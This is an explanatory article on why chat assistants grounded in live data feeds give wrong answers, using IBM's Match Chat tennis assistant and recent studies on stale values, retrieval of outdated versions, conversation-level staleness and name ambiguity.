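# Factual errors in chat assistants that answer from live data feeds

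## What happens between the data feed and the answer, and what counts as an error?

Some chat assistants answer questions about things that change by the minute, such as match scores, share prices, league standings, and election-night counts. The user types a question in ordinary words, a program looks up the current figures, and a language model turns them into a sentence. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, and a chat assistant lets users hold a conversation with one.

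A language model on its own is a poor source for a live score, because its knowledge of players and leagues comes from training text that stops at some date. *Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Alibaba on a live sports product, points out that this built-in knowledge changes more slowly than sports facts do, so it may no longer match players' current status, statistics and standings. The usual remedy is grounding, which means giving the model retrieved data along with the question and asking it to answer from that data. The data can be documents, such as news articles, but scores and prices more often come from a data feed, which is a stream or regularly updated store of structured records in which each value has a fixed label.

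Here is a small record of that kind, with an invented match and players. It is written in JSON, a common plain-text format for labelled values.

```
{
  "match": "Keller v Osei",
  "status": "in progress, set 2",
  "recorded_at": "15:42:10",
  "Keller": { "break_points_won": 3, "break_point_chances": 9 },
  "Osei":   { "break_points_won": 2, "break_point_chances": 3 }
}
```

In tennis, the serving player usually wins the game. A break point is a point that would win the game for the receiver, and a receiver who wins it has "converted" it. Keller has converted three of nine break points, and Osei has converted two of three. A snapshot is the exact state of the feed at one moment, as the assistant read it.

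A chat assistant can still make mistakes in many ways even when its answers are grounded in live data. The easiest way to see where is to follow one question through a working system.

### One question through Match Chat

Match Chat is an assistant that IBM built for the websites and apps of two tennis tournaments, Wimbledon and the US Open. IBM (2025) announced it in June as a new feature for Wimbledon, and the US Open followed in August. *Match Chat* (Baughman, Akay and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and reports nearly one million users across both tournaments. The assistant is among the best documented of its kind, and the best documented ones are mostly in sports.

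IBM's US Open announcement (2025) gives an example of a question a fan might type: "who has converted more break points in the match?" The data behind the answer includes the umpire's input, notes from courtside statisticians and radar readings, according to IBM's article on the technology at the US Open (2025). Each point played yields 156 data points, and dozens of staff in a room beneath Arthur Ashe Stadium check the incoming data. TechFinitive's *Behind the scenes at Wimbledon 2025* (2025) lists serve speed and direction, the type of return, the length of the rally, and whether the point ended in a winner, a forced error or an unforced one. Someone has to judge which of those three endings applies. Break points are among the safer things to ask about because they follow directly from the score.

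The system publishes a message as each event comes in, and programs subscribed to that match turn the messages into JSON feeds. Baughman and colleagues list nine feeds, including scores, match statistics, player statistics, head-to-head records, the draw and a point-by-point log. More than 300 statistics build up over a match and update within seconds of play.

The fan's question, limited to 100 characters, first reaches a cache of recent replies. If someone else sent the identical request within the past two seconds, the cache returns the same reply and the question goes no further. IBM needed the cache because it was planning for peaks of 900 requests a second.

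If a question is not answered from the cache, a program screens it for abuse and checks that any player it names is in the current match. A classifier then converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding), adds flags for telltale keywords, and uses 100 decision trees to sort it into one of six categories: match statistics, player statistics, predictions, biography, logistics, and live point-by-point data. The team started with 627 hand-labelled questions and expanded them to 1,379 with WordNet, a database of related words. They trained the classifier on 1,263 of these and tested it on the other 116, of which it sorted 85.7% correctly.

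The break-point question belongs under match statistics. If the system files it under player statistics, the later steps could search the player's historical record and give the fan a correct number for the right player but the wrong period. To guard against this, when no category stands out, the system asks the user to confirm the topic or passes the question to a separate knowledge base, which also covers parking, tickets and food. Over 96% of queries came through guided prompts in the app, where the fan's menu choices often supply the category. The one-in-seven rate therefore probably overstates how often real questions were misclassified.

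From here the question can take one of two routes. If the user's choices leave little doubt about what they want, a program fills in one of 135 templates, which are fixed sentences with slots for values, instead of using a language model. Templates and prewritten text on static subjects together handled more than half of all traffic without the model. A template cannot add an invented remark, but the program can still insert an outdated value or choose the wrong template.

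Other questions go through a chain of small programs that IBM calls agents. A tools agent picks the data extractor for the question's category, and the extractor pulls the relevant values from the feeds. According to the IBM video *Live AI Tennis Match Assistant*, the data is then presented either as raw JSON with its original labels or in more descriptive wording that is easier for the model to interpret. The values go into a prompt for Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. The prompt averages about 1,230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the reply about 35, generally a single sentence. For open-ended questions, the reply also draws on a short explanation of why and how. A model judge scores the result, and then a last agent uses fixed rules to tidy number formats, plurals and the names of rounds.

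All this has to happen quickly. If the model has not replied within six seconds, the system falls back on cheaper ways of answering, in this order:

1. The model writes the answer directly from the extracted data. This is the preferred route and took 6.42 seconds on average in the team's timing tests, with a maximum of 25.42.
2. A program generates plain factual sentences from the feeds, and the model summarises those closest in meaning to the question. Average: 1.24 seconds.
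3. If that summary also takes more than six seconds, the user gets the single closest sentence as it stands, with a note that it may be less precise. Average: 0.21 seconds.

The preferred route's average time was above the cut-off, so it must have timed out on many questions. It is unclear how well the limit held, because Baughman and colleagues give an average response time of 6.25 seconds in their abstract but later say that every question got a reply within six seconds. These cannot both be true of the same test. In the video, the presenter describes the first two routes as running in parallel, "almost like a race".

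The third route deserves some suspicion because closeness in meaning shows only that a sentence is on the same subject as the question, not that it answers it. In the invented match, "Osei has faced nine break points" is true and is worded much like the fan's question, but the fan cannot learn from it who has converted more.

For Alibaba's product, Chen and colleagues use a model that writes queries in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, whereas Match Chat relies on extractors prepared in advance. A query can combine tables in ways that nobody anticipated, so the product can answer a much wider range of questions. This also adds a source of error, because a badly written query can return a genuine number from the database that answers a different question from the one the user asked.

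Match Chat came back in 2026. In June, IBM (2026) announced that year's Wimbledon features, which included an expanded set of live match data, photos and video in some replies, and a companion tool called Key Moments that explains swings in a player's chance of winning. In August, IBM (2026) announced much the same for the US Open. The reviewer in TechFinitive's *The one real lesson to learn from Wimbledon 2026’s new tech* (2026) expected the enhanced assistant to do the same job as the year before, apart from the pictures. Neither IBM announcement stated whether the cache, the six-second limit or the fallbacks had changed, so the 2025 paper remains the best guide to how the assistant works internally.

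### Live, frozen and written in advance

"Live data" only loosely describes what Match Chat draws on. Much of it does not change during the tournament, and some of it is prose written by another language model.

| Kind of data | Examples | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Score, match statistics, point-by-point log, live win probability | During play, within seconds |
| Updated between matches | A player's total time on court | After each match |
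| Frozen | Head-to-head record, seed, ranking, career wins and losses, Grand Slam titles | Before the tournament starts, then not until it ends |
| Written earlier by a model | Summaries and background on players and courts | When the system generates a new version or an editor revises it |

Freezing the values is a sensible way to save work, but they become outdated at predictable times. A singles finalist has normally won six matches by the time of the final, so a career record fixed before the first round is six wins short. A head-to-head record is correct while the two players are on court but one match behind once they finish, and Match Chat continues to take questions after a match ends. All these figures are correct for the start of the tournament, but they become errors when an answer presents them as current.

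Win probability updates after every point, but it is an estimate that IBM's own software computes from pre-match odds and a measure of momentum, rather than a record of something that happened on court. Whether an assistant reports the estimate accurately is a separate question from whether the estimate was good.

Text from an earlier model carries a different risk. If a stored summary credits a player with one title too many, the model that answers the fan will receive the error as a supplied fact and repeat it. Human review is the safeguard, but the paper leaves some doubt about how much of it took place, because Baughman and colleagues write in one passage that editors can optionally review this material before publication and in another that human annotators have reviewed the content the agents query.

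Users cannot easily tell which kind of data they are getting. In usability sessions with 33 people, 19% were unsure where the information came from and 38% did not understand how the system made its match predictions.

### Five kinds of error

Consider again who has converted more break points in the Keller and Osei record. The right answer is Keller, by three to two. Suppose that Keller's third conversion came at 15:38.

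| Kind of error | Example answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stale value | "They are level, with two each." | This was right until 15:38. The assistant used an old copy of the record. |
| Entity mix-up | "Osei, by three to two." | The values are real, but each belongs to the other player. |
| Wrong statistic | "Keller has had nine break points to Osei's three." | These are chances, and the fan asked about conversions. |
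| Invented addition | "Keller, by three to two, thanks to a more aggressive return." | The record holds nothing about anyone's return. |
| Misleading omission | "Keller has been better on break points, winning three to Osei's two." | Keller needed nine chances and Osei only three. |

The boundaries are less clear than they look in a table. An invented addition might be true. Keller, for example, may really be returning more aggressively. But the assistant had no grounds for saying so, and the same habit will eventually produce a false remark. Open-ended questions lead to this most often because they call for an explanation, which a table of counts seldom contains.

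Whether an omission counts as an error depends even more on what the user wanted. "Keller, by three to two" fully answers the question the fan typed, and nobody would call it an error. But it would mislead a fan who used it to judge who has played these points better, because Osei's success rate is 67% and Keller's is 33%. A system that aims for one-sentence replies will often have this problem. Longer replies don't eliminate it, because any summary leaves something out, and people can reasonably disagree about when a missing figure would have changed the reader's mind.

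One sentence can also contain several errors, so it helps to divide an answer into claims, each a single checkable statement, before deciding what is wrong with it. For example, "Osei leads by three to two after saving six break points" contains claims about who leads, the score, and the break points saved. In the record, Keller leads, and the score is correct only if the names are reversed. The claim about break points is true, because Osei faced nine and lost three.

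### Faithful and correct

An answer is faithful if the data the assistant received supports it, even if that data is wrong. It is correct if it is true of the world at the time it refers to. An answer is usually both or neither, but all four combinations are possible. In each example below, the assistant's snapshot shows Keller ahead by three to two.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "Keller leads by three to two." The record matches what has happened on court. | "Keller leads by three to two." Osei has just converted a third, and the feed has yet to record it. |
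| **Not faithful** | "Keller, a left-hander, leads by three to two." Keller is left-handed, but the record does not mention it. | "Osei leads by three to two." Keller is ahead, both in the record and on court. |

Users care whether an answer is correct, but builders mostly test whether it is faithful to the snapshot, because the computer has the snapshot stored and can't check the court itself. Match Chat's judge, for example, scores how well an answer matches the supplied facts, and the system's published accuracy of 92.83% is the share of answers that passed. This kind of check catches the swapped names in the bottom right cell, but it will always pass the answer in the top right cell, because nothing in the snapshot shows the mistake. Catching that mistake requires a second source, such as a later snapshot or a person watching the match.

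People disagree about how to treat the bottom left cell, which covers true statements that aren't in the data. A strict rule against anything outside the data would remove the remark about Keller being left-handed, along with much of the harmless background that makes an answer pleasant to read. The argument for a strict rule is that a program comparing the answer with the record can't tell this remark from a false one. How much to allow should probably depend on the subject. A stray comment about a tennis player's playing hand does little harm, but one about a company next to its share price might cost someone money.

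An answer can also be faithful and correct but still bad. "Keller has had nine break points to Osei's three" is true, and the record supports it, but it answers a different question from the one the user asked. An answer with a misleading omission is similar, since every number in it is right. Tests of only faithfulness and correctness would count the numbers in both as successes, so relevance and completeness need separate tests.

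### Four times

The definition of "correct" refers to a time, and a live answer involves at least four of them: when the event happened, when the feed recorded it, when the assistant read the feed, and when the user reads the answer. They need not fall in that order. Here is how the answer in the top right cell of the table might come about:

| Clock | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15:42:30 | Osei converts a third break point, making it three each |
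| 15:42:33 | The assistant reads the feed, which still shows three to two |
| 15:42:36 | The feed records Osei's point |
| 15:42:39 | The user reads "Keller leads by three to two" |

When the user sees the answer, it is nine seconds behind play on the court and three seconds behind the feed. With a faster language model, the user would only have seen the wrong answer sooner, because the snapshot was already out of date when the assistant took it. If the assistant had read the feed four seconds later, the answer would have been right.

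In Match Chat, the umpire, statisticians, sensors and message system together take a matter of seconds to turn an event into a record. For frozen data, that gap lasts until the tournament ends, by design. The gap between the assistant reading the record and the user reading the answer is mostly the model's writing time, which is up to six seconds on the preferred route. The cache can add up to two more seconds by giving one user's reply to another. The system can't control any delay after that. A chat message stays on the screen, so someone who puts the phone down for a game and picks it up again will still see "Keller leads" in the present tense.

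The wording of the answer therefore affects whether it is correct. "Keller leads by three to two" describes the score at the moment of reading, so it is false from 15:42:30 onwards. "At 15:42:10, Keller led by three to two" uses the same snapshot but remains true.

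## Why does the assistant give out-of-date values?

A stale value can reach the user in four ways. The value may change while the answer is on its way. The system's designers may have deliberately frozen the field, for example until a tournament ends. A search may return both the old and new values, and the model may use the old one. Or the assistant may answer from a lookup it made earlier in the conversation. The right fix depends on the cause, and a faster model helps only with the first.

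### Delay

How much a delay matters depends on how often the value changes. A rough estimate needs only two numbers: the age of the value when the user reads it, and the average rate at which it changes. Suppose that changes arrive at random, independently of one another, and at a steady rate. Divide the age into many short slices. The chance of a change in any one slice is the rate times the length of the slice, and the value survives only if every slice passes without a change. Multiplying all the chances of "no change" together gives a product that approaches e^(−rate × age) as the slices get shorter, where e is about 2.718. So:

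```
chance that the value has changed = 1 − e^(−rate × age)
```

The score in a Match Chat reply can be eight seconds old on arrival if the model uses its full six seconds and the reply then stays in the two-second cache until just before it expires. If a point ends every 40 seconds on average (an illustrative figure, not one from IBM), rate × age is 8/40, or 0.2, and the chance that the score has changed is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%.

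The same sum works for the other response times that Baughman and colleagues measured:

| Situation | Age of the value | Chance that the score has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Closest-sentence fallback, average | 0.21 s | 0.5% |
| Summary fallback, average | 1.24 s | 3% |
| Preferred route, average | 6.42 s | 15% |
| Six-second limit plus the full cache time | 8 s | 18% |
| The same, with the feed itself six seconds behind | 14 s | 30% |
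| Average in a stress test without templates or other shielding | 20.10 s | 39% |
| Preferred route, slowest reply | 25.42 s | 47% |

The fallback rows apply only if the program reads the feed again when it falls back. If it reuses the snapshot from six seconds earlier, the value in the quick answer is as old as the value in the slow answer would have been.

The formula can also be used to find how old a value can be for a given risk of error. To keep the chance of a changed score below 5%, the value can be at most about two seconds old when the user reads it, and Match Chat's cache alone can add that much delay. IBM's team set a looser goal for the win-probability feed, which was to keep latency below the time two consecutive points take. This would allow an estimate that doesn't include the latest point.

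Some of the assumptions are false for tennis. Players rest between points, so one point cannot end immediately after another, but this makes little difference. If points ended exactly every 40 seconds and fans asked at random moments, the chance would be 8/40, or 20%, instead of 18%. It matters more that fans don't ask at random moments. When someone asks straight after a point, the next change is some way off, but the feed is also most likely to be missing the point just played. The rate of scoring isn't steady either. It drops to zero at a change of ends or when it rains, and about a third of Match Chat's use took place outside live matches, when the score could not change.

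Different fields in the same match also change at different rates. If a player converts a break point about every ten minutes, a count of conversions that is eight seconds old has only a 1.3% chance of being wrong. Some changes don't affect the answer. For example, a new point always changes the exact score, but it often leaves the same player ahead.

The formula is less useful for share prices. A heavily traded share may change price several times a second, so the chance that an eight-second-old price has changed is close to 100%, even though the price may only have moved by a cent and back. It is more useful to estimate the size of the error than the chance of one. If prices move roughly like a random walk, the typical error grows with the square root of the price's age, so a delay four times as long roughly doubles it. Election counts break the assumption in another way, because they arrive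 in batches. The total can stay the same for half an hour and then jump when a large district reports.

### Fields frozen by design

A frozen field causes errors at predictable times, unlike delay, which causes them by chance. One of Match Chat's frozen fields is a player's win–loss record for the year. A Grand Slam singles draw has 128 players, and each round halves the number of players, so the champion has to win seven matches. If Keller arrives with 30 wins this year and takes the title without any opponent withdrawing, Keller will have 37 wins, but the assistant's figure will still be 30.

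The error affects every player, not only champions. By the end of the first round, each frozen record is missing one match, which is a win for 64 players and a loss for the other 64. The error grows by one match with each further round a player plays, so it is largest for those still in the draw in the second week, who are presumably also the players fans ask about most.

Freezing doesn't cause errors in many other fields. A player's date of birth never changes, and their seed stays the same throughout the event. The official tour rankings don't change during a Grand Slam, so a frozen ranking stays correct until the tournament ends. Errors occur only when the real value changes more often than the system updates its copy.

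Checking the answer against the snapshot won't catch Keller's missing wins, because the snapshot also lists 30. Snapshots that mix frozen and updated fields are even more confusing, because a finalist's record can include the time on court from six matches but none of the wins.

There are two easy fixes. One is to rename the field from "wins this year" to "wins this year before the tournament", so that the model may describe it correctly. The other is to have a program add the wins from the current tournament, which are already in the system's score feed. But if the data supplier updates the yearly total midway through the tournament, the program will count several wins twice.

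### Old and new values side by side

An assistant can give an out-of-date value when its source keeps old values alongside new ones. A feed that keeps one record per match avoids this because each new score overwrites the old one. But many assistants also search text, such as match reports, product pages, saved notes, or sentences generated from a feed, and the old text often remains after new text is added. A structured source can have the same problem if it is a log, since a point-by-point log contains every score so far in the match.

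Systems usually search text by similarity, converting the question and each stored sentence into embeddings and returning the sentences closest to the question. For example, "Keller leads by two to one on break points" and "Keller leads by three to two on break points" are about equally close to "who has converted more break points?". The question names the player or the subject but can't name the value the user wants to know, and the comparison doesn't take time into account.

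Similarity scores are a poor way to detect that one stored sentence has replaced another. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) scored the similarity of 98 pairs of facts, where 1 is a perfect match. Pairs in which the second fact contradicted the first averaged 0.812, slightly higher than the 0.800 average for pairs in which it only restated the first. This makes sense, because changing a port number from 8000 to 8080 alters one word, while rephrasing a sentence alters most of its words. A rule that discards near-identical sentences as duplicates would therefore discard updates. Yadav also reports a score of 0.59 for telling the types of pair apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the abstract and results section are inconsistent about which types it compares. The averages are easier to interpret, though each rests on only two or three dozen pairs.

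*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested what search returns when both outdated and current values of a fact are stored. It used 892 public facts that changed at least once between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rode for or who owned a company. A program turned each version of a fact into a sentence, stored the sentences in chronological order, and asked for the current value. On the 468 facts set aside for the final test, embedding search ranked an outdated sentence first 53% of the time, and keyword search did so 59% of the time.

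An obvious repair is to take the two closest sentences and move the newer one to the top. This raised the share of questions with the current sentence in first place from 46% to 93%. But a language model reads everything it receives, including the sentences further down. Murshed gave the top five sentences to two models, with and without the year of each sentence, and counted correct answers:

| What the store does | Qwen2.5 14B, no years | GLM-4.6, no years | Qwen2.5 14B, with years | GLM-4.6, with years |
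|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every version, closest first | 56% | 61% | 96% | 96% |
| Keeps every version, newer of the top two first | 33% | 68% | 96% | 94% |
| Overwrites old versions | 98% | 97% | 98% | 97% |

Without years in the text, the repair that doubled the search score lowered Qwen's answer score by 23 points. The order of the sentences seems to be part of the reason. When Murshed reversed it, the same repair raised Qwen's score by 14 points. Qwen may have treated whichever version came last as the latest.

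A second comparison rules out most other explanations. Murshed built two stores that returned the same first sentence for each of the 468 questions and differed only in whether old versions of that sentence remained below it. Without years, Qwen answered 98% of questions correctly from the store with no old versions and 33% from the store that kept them. With years, it answered 98% correctly from both.

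Putting a date on every value may not solve the problem, because models can abandon a right answer after reading an outdated document. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. They asked models each question first without a document and then with a genuine but outdated one, and counted how often a right answer became wrong. With no instruction to trust the document, this happened to 30% of answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model. With an instruction to follow the document, the rates were 66% and 75%. Stronger models were also affected. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without a document, but abandoned 74 of those answers after reading one outdated document.

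The most useful part of the study for live data is a smaller test with 50 of the reversals. Each model received the same old document, question and answer options twice, with only the date of the question changed. The document was still valid on just one of the dates, so ideally the model would follow it on that date and reject it on the other, but changing the date alone made little difference. When the prompt also included the date the guidance stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases. The larger Llama model switched correctly in 47 cases when this information was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a small table. The smaller models improved less.

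These results are compatible because the two tests set different tasks. Murshed's test gave the model both versions, each with a year, so it only had to choose the later one. Ahmed and colleagues gave the model a single old document, so it had to infer from a date that something must have changed since. A timestamp therefore helps a model choose between two values, but is much less useful for showing that its only value has expired. For that, the record needs an expiry time. Nobody can supply one for a tennis score, because the next point has no set time, but it is easy for a frozen field such as the wins total, which expires when the player's first match ends.

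In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in web search. They used 144 questions about changing facts to trace the failures of two leading models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had usually found the page they needed, and the most common cause of failure was that other pages misled them. In a controlled version, GPT-5.4-mini answered 71% of questions correctly from the right pages alone and 65% when the researchers added outdated pages. Its accuracy fell to 56% when they added both outdated pages and pages on a similar but different subject, such as an American record instead of a world record.

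Outdated pages reduced accuracy only slightly, probably because every page carried a date. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of old and current pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points, so the models relied partly on the dates. That works as long as the dates are right, but a feed that stamps records with the time it sent them, instead of the time of the event, could make an old score look new.

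None of these studies tested a live feed, and some of their findings transfer better than others:

- The flip rates of Ahmed and colleagues probably don't transfer. They count cases in which a model knew the right answer and gave it up, and no model knows the score of a match in progress. What does carry over is the effect of the instruction, since grounding is much like telling a model to follow the document.
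- The difficulty of having several versions is likely to be worse in a log. Murshed's facts had 2.1 values each on average, while a tennis match can pass through hundreds of scores. The repair that puts the newer of the top two sentences first found the current value for 97% of facts with two versions, but for only 53% of the 45 facts with three or more.
- Timescales differ. Murshed's dates were years. The facts that Hu and colleagues used change over days or weeks, and they write that data changing by the minute or second needs specialised tools instead of general web search. Whether models are as good with timestamps 26 seconds apart is an open question, though an ordinary program can compare them without error.
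- Feeds have one large advantage, which is that every value arrives with a fixed label.

### Replacing the old value

That label makes another approach possible, in which the old value never reaches the model. The program gives each value a key, made up of what the value is about and which property it describes. When a new value arrives with the same key, the program retires the old one. In the invented match, it would work like this:

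```
key: Keller v Osei / Osei / break_points_won

value 2   recorded 15:31:02   retired 15:42:36
value 3   recorded 15:42:36   current
```

A search then looks only at current values. There is no judgement about similarity and no decision for the language model to make.

Yadav built a system of this kind, called MemStrata, and tested it on four sets of 20 to 30 software changes, such as renamed functions and new version numbers. The share of questions answered correctly was 20% to 43% with ordinary similarity search, depending on the set, and 95% to 100% with MemStrata. When the model had to answer every question, it gave the old value in 15% to 40% of cases with ordinary search, compared with 3% on one set and 0% on the others with MemStrata.

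Yadav makes and sells this system, the tests are small, and the sentences all follow simple patterns. A more specific reservation is that the test sentences carried no dates, so the model in the ordinary system had no way to tell old values from new ones. Yadav describes its errors as unavoidable, but Murshed's results suggest that a date on each sentence would have prevented most of them. The error rates support this, since they were lowest for version numbers, where a model can guess that the higher one is newer. The same guess would usually work for aces or goals in a log, but it would be useless for prices.

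When both versions are available, either removing the old value or showing the dates and letting the model choose can work. Removal is better for a live feed because it is faster. On Yadav's hardware, retrieval with MemStrata took about 2.1 seconds, while the systems that used a language model to rank or check the results took 16 to 18. If a point is scored about every 40 seconds, the score has about a one-in-three chance of changing during the longer wait, so the value the model picks as freshest could easily be out of date by the time it answers.

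Removal has costs and limits of its own. The simplest form keeps whatever arrived last, which is a mistake if messages arrive out of order. Murshed simulated this by letting the latest version of some facts arrive before the version it replaced:

| Share of facts whose updates arrived in the wrong order | Current value found |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 25% | 73% |
| 50% | 49% |

These errors are hard to detect because the store contains one old value and nothing that contradicts it. When Murshed scrambled the order of arrival, replacing a value only if the new one had a later timestamp kept the result at 97% throughout. When Murshed scrambled the timestamps instead, that rule fell to 49%, while the simple form, which relies on order of arrival, was unaffected. Whoever runs the system therefore has to know whether to trust the timestamps or the order of arrival, unless the feed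 numbers its messages in sequence.

Corrections can also lead to out-of-date values, and Murshed left them out of the tests. When a video referee cancels a goal, the score goes down, so the higher score is no longer the newer one. If the correction carries the time of the original goal instead of the time of the decision, a rule based on timestamps may treat it as out of date and discard it.

Some questions can only be answered with old values, such as what the score was at the end of the first set or whether a price has dropped since last week. Marking old values as retired, instead of deleting them, keeps these questions answerable and makes a wrong replacement reversible. In Murshed's test, this did not reduce accuracy when the keys were reliable, but it required storing 995 sentences, compared with 467 for deletion. The ratio would be far larger for a score with hundreds of updates.

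Finding the current value also depends on the key, which identifies the earlier value that a new one replaces. Murshed's best simple method matched people's full names and found the current value 97% of the time. When later sentences used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", this fell to 17% because the method could no longer match sentences about the same person. Asking a language model to make the match gave 85% with full names and 46% with short forms, but took nearly one model call per sentence. A feed with proper identifiers avoids the problem, provided that the program replaces old values before turning the data into sentences. Once "Osei / break_points_won" has become "Osei has now taken two of them", the key has to be worked out again from the text.

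Finally, marking a value as out of date doesn't help if the search doesn't use the mark. Murshed found this problem in Graphiti, a published memory system for AI assistants. Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid, but its default search didn't use the marks and put the current value first only 35% of the time. Ranking valid facts first raised this to 83%. An early release of another system, Mem0, had a step for updating old entries, but in a later release that step no longer ran when new facts came in.

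### Earlier lookups in a conversation

A fan asks for the score at 15:42, chats about something else, and at 15:50 asks "so who's ahead now?" A language model rereads the whole conversation each time it replies, including the data from the first lookup. If neither the model nor the program around it fetches the score again, the answer will use a score that is eight minutes old. At a rate of one point every 40 seconds, the score has almost certainly changed.

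*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) demonstrates the mistake with a coding agent working on an online shop's settings. The agent reads a file that sets the threshold for free shipping at 100. Something then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When the user asks whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent says no because the old value is still in its conversation.

Models are poor at judging when to repeat a lookup. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) describes a test using conversations written for 76 situations, ranging from published specifications, which hardly change, to stock markets, which change by the second. Each conversation ended with a question that the model could answer from an earlier lookup, after a short, medium or long gap. Human annotators decided whether a sensible assistant would look again. The study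 compared 18 models with the annotators on the 3,016 cases with a clear human verdict, using a score on which random guessing gets 50%.

Without timestamps, the models had no information about how much time had passed, and the best one scored slightly above 55%. But even with a timestamp on every message, no model reached 65%. Most models responded to the timestamps by looking things up more often, whether or not they needed to. They also looked things up more in longer conversations, as if they were going by the number of messages instead of the time elapsed. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning passages that the researchers could read contained a timestamp.

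A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but did little for most others. Further training on the humans' choices produced large gains, though the team tried this only on models with at most eight billion parameters. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

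Past success may make an assistant less careful. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) let agents complete a task with a calendar, task list or mail tool, then silently changed how the tool worked. Agents with earlier experience consulted the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs, and they mostly failed where agents new to the tool succeeded. This is only indirect evidence about out-of-date values, because the experiment changed the tools and not the data, but both kinds of error can come from reusing what worked last time without checking.

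Looking up a value again doesn't fully solve the problem, because the old result is still in the conversation alongside the new one. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the term "state drift" for cases where a model has the current information but acts on an earlier version. Better searching can't prevent this, because the search has already returned the current information.

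Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, measured how quickly accuracy falls as updates pile up. They gave 39 models a long list in which each of 46 categories, such as "musical instrument", took on one value after another, then asked for the latest value of each. *Unable to Forget* (2025) had used the same kind of test. The models averaged 94% accuracy when each category had appeared three times, and 3% when each had appeared 300 times. Psychologists call this proactive interference, meaning that earlier material gets in the way of later material.

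About 56% of the wrong answers were earlier values of the same category, most of the rest were failures to give any value, and few were invented. To a user, an earlier value looks like the result of a stale feed, even though the feed was up to date and the model had received the right number. Accuracy also varied widely between models. On a combined score with a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 got 170 and OpenAI's o1 got 22, and larger models were not reliably better. Anyone who plans to put a long series of updates into a prompt should test the particular model first.

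The wording of an update can also affect whether the model uses it. Some systems save a model's processed version of a long background text, so that the model doesn't have to reread it for every question, and supply later changes separately. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, tested this setup mainly on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. For questions that required combining two facts, the model used a single realistic correction only about a third of the time, and under a tenth of the time once 512 revisions had accumulated. It used a correction that named the question in more than nine cases out of ten, but a bare labelled value, which is what a raw feed supplies, in only one out of ten. Naming the question is not a safe fix, however, because the model accepted false corrections worded this way almost as readily as true ones.

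These are reasons to let a program decide when to fetch a value again. The delay formula sets a maximum age for each field, and the program fetches the value again once the last lookup is older than that. With a 5% tolerance, the maximum age is about two seconds for a score that changes every 40 seconds and about 31 seconds for a statistic that changes every ten minutes. Since the model may take six seconds to write its reply, the program has to look up the score for every question about it, and even then the answer will miss the 5% target. The program can look up a ranking once for the whole tournament.

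The program can also replace results by key in the conversation itself, removing the old result from the model's input when it adds the new one. The assistant's earlier replies are harder to deal with. "Keller leads by three to two" stays in the conversation but has no key, and deleting it would leave a follow-up such as "has that changed?" with nothing to refer to. If the reply included the time of the snapshot, the model would at least have two dated values to choose between.

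## Why does the assistant look up the wrong person, team or statistic?

Replacing old values by key keeps a figure up to date, but the program can still read the wrong key. If a fan asks how many break points Keller has won and the program reads Osei's entry, the answer will be a real, current figure for the wrong player. This kind of entity mix-up can happen when a name matches several records or when a model reads the wrong cell of a table. An assistant can also find the right player but calculate the wrong statistic, usually because its database query means something slightly different from the question.

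### Names that fit more than one record

Users often refer to people and things in words that don't identify a single database entry. A fan types a surname, a nickname or "she". A shopper leaves "Pro Max" off the name of a phone. An investor types a company's name when the feed lists shares by ticker, the short code for a share on an exchange. Google's parent company has two tickers (GOOG and GOOGL), usually at slightly different prices. About thirty US states have a Washington County, so an assistant that reports election counts may look up the wrong one if the user doesn't name the state.

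Full names don't always identify one person. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on detecting unclear questions, gives the example of Billy Preston, the name of both a basketball player and a musician. The wording of "how old is Billy Preston?" doesn't show that the question is ambiguous. A system can detect the ambiguity only if it has information that two people share the name.

Text search adds to the risk. A search across a whole collection can return similar passages about different people or products, and the model may then blend them (*MES-RAG*, 2025). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models handle such results. In one example, the retrieved documents give the birth years of two Michael Jordans, the basketball player (1963) and a professor (1956), and a good answer includes both. The 500 questions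 had an average of 2.2 valid answers each, and the researchers mixed in false and irrelevant documents. The best result from existing methods was 32.6% of questions exactly right, with Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Match Chat used in 2025. Some failures must be due to the false documents, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of shared names.

Wang and colleagues got better results by having a separate copy of the model read each document before the copies compared their answers. On another test, with shared names but no planted falsehoods, the method scored up to 11.4 percentage points higher than an existing one. But it needs several model calls for every question, which is hard to fit into a six-second limit.

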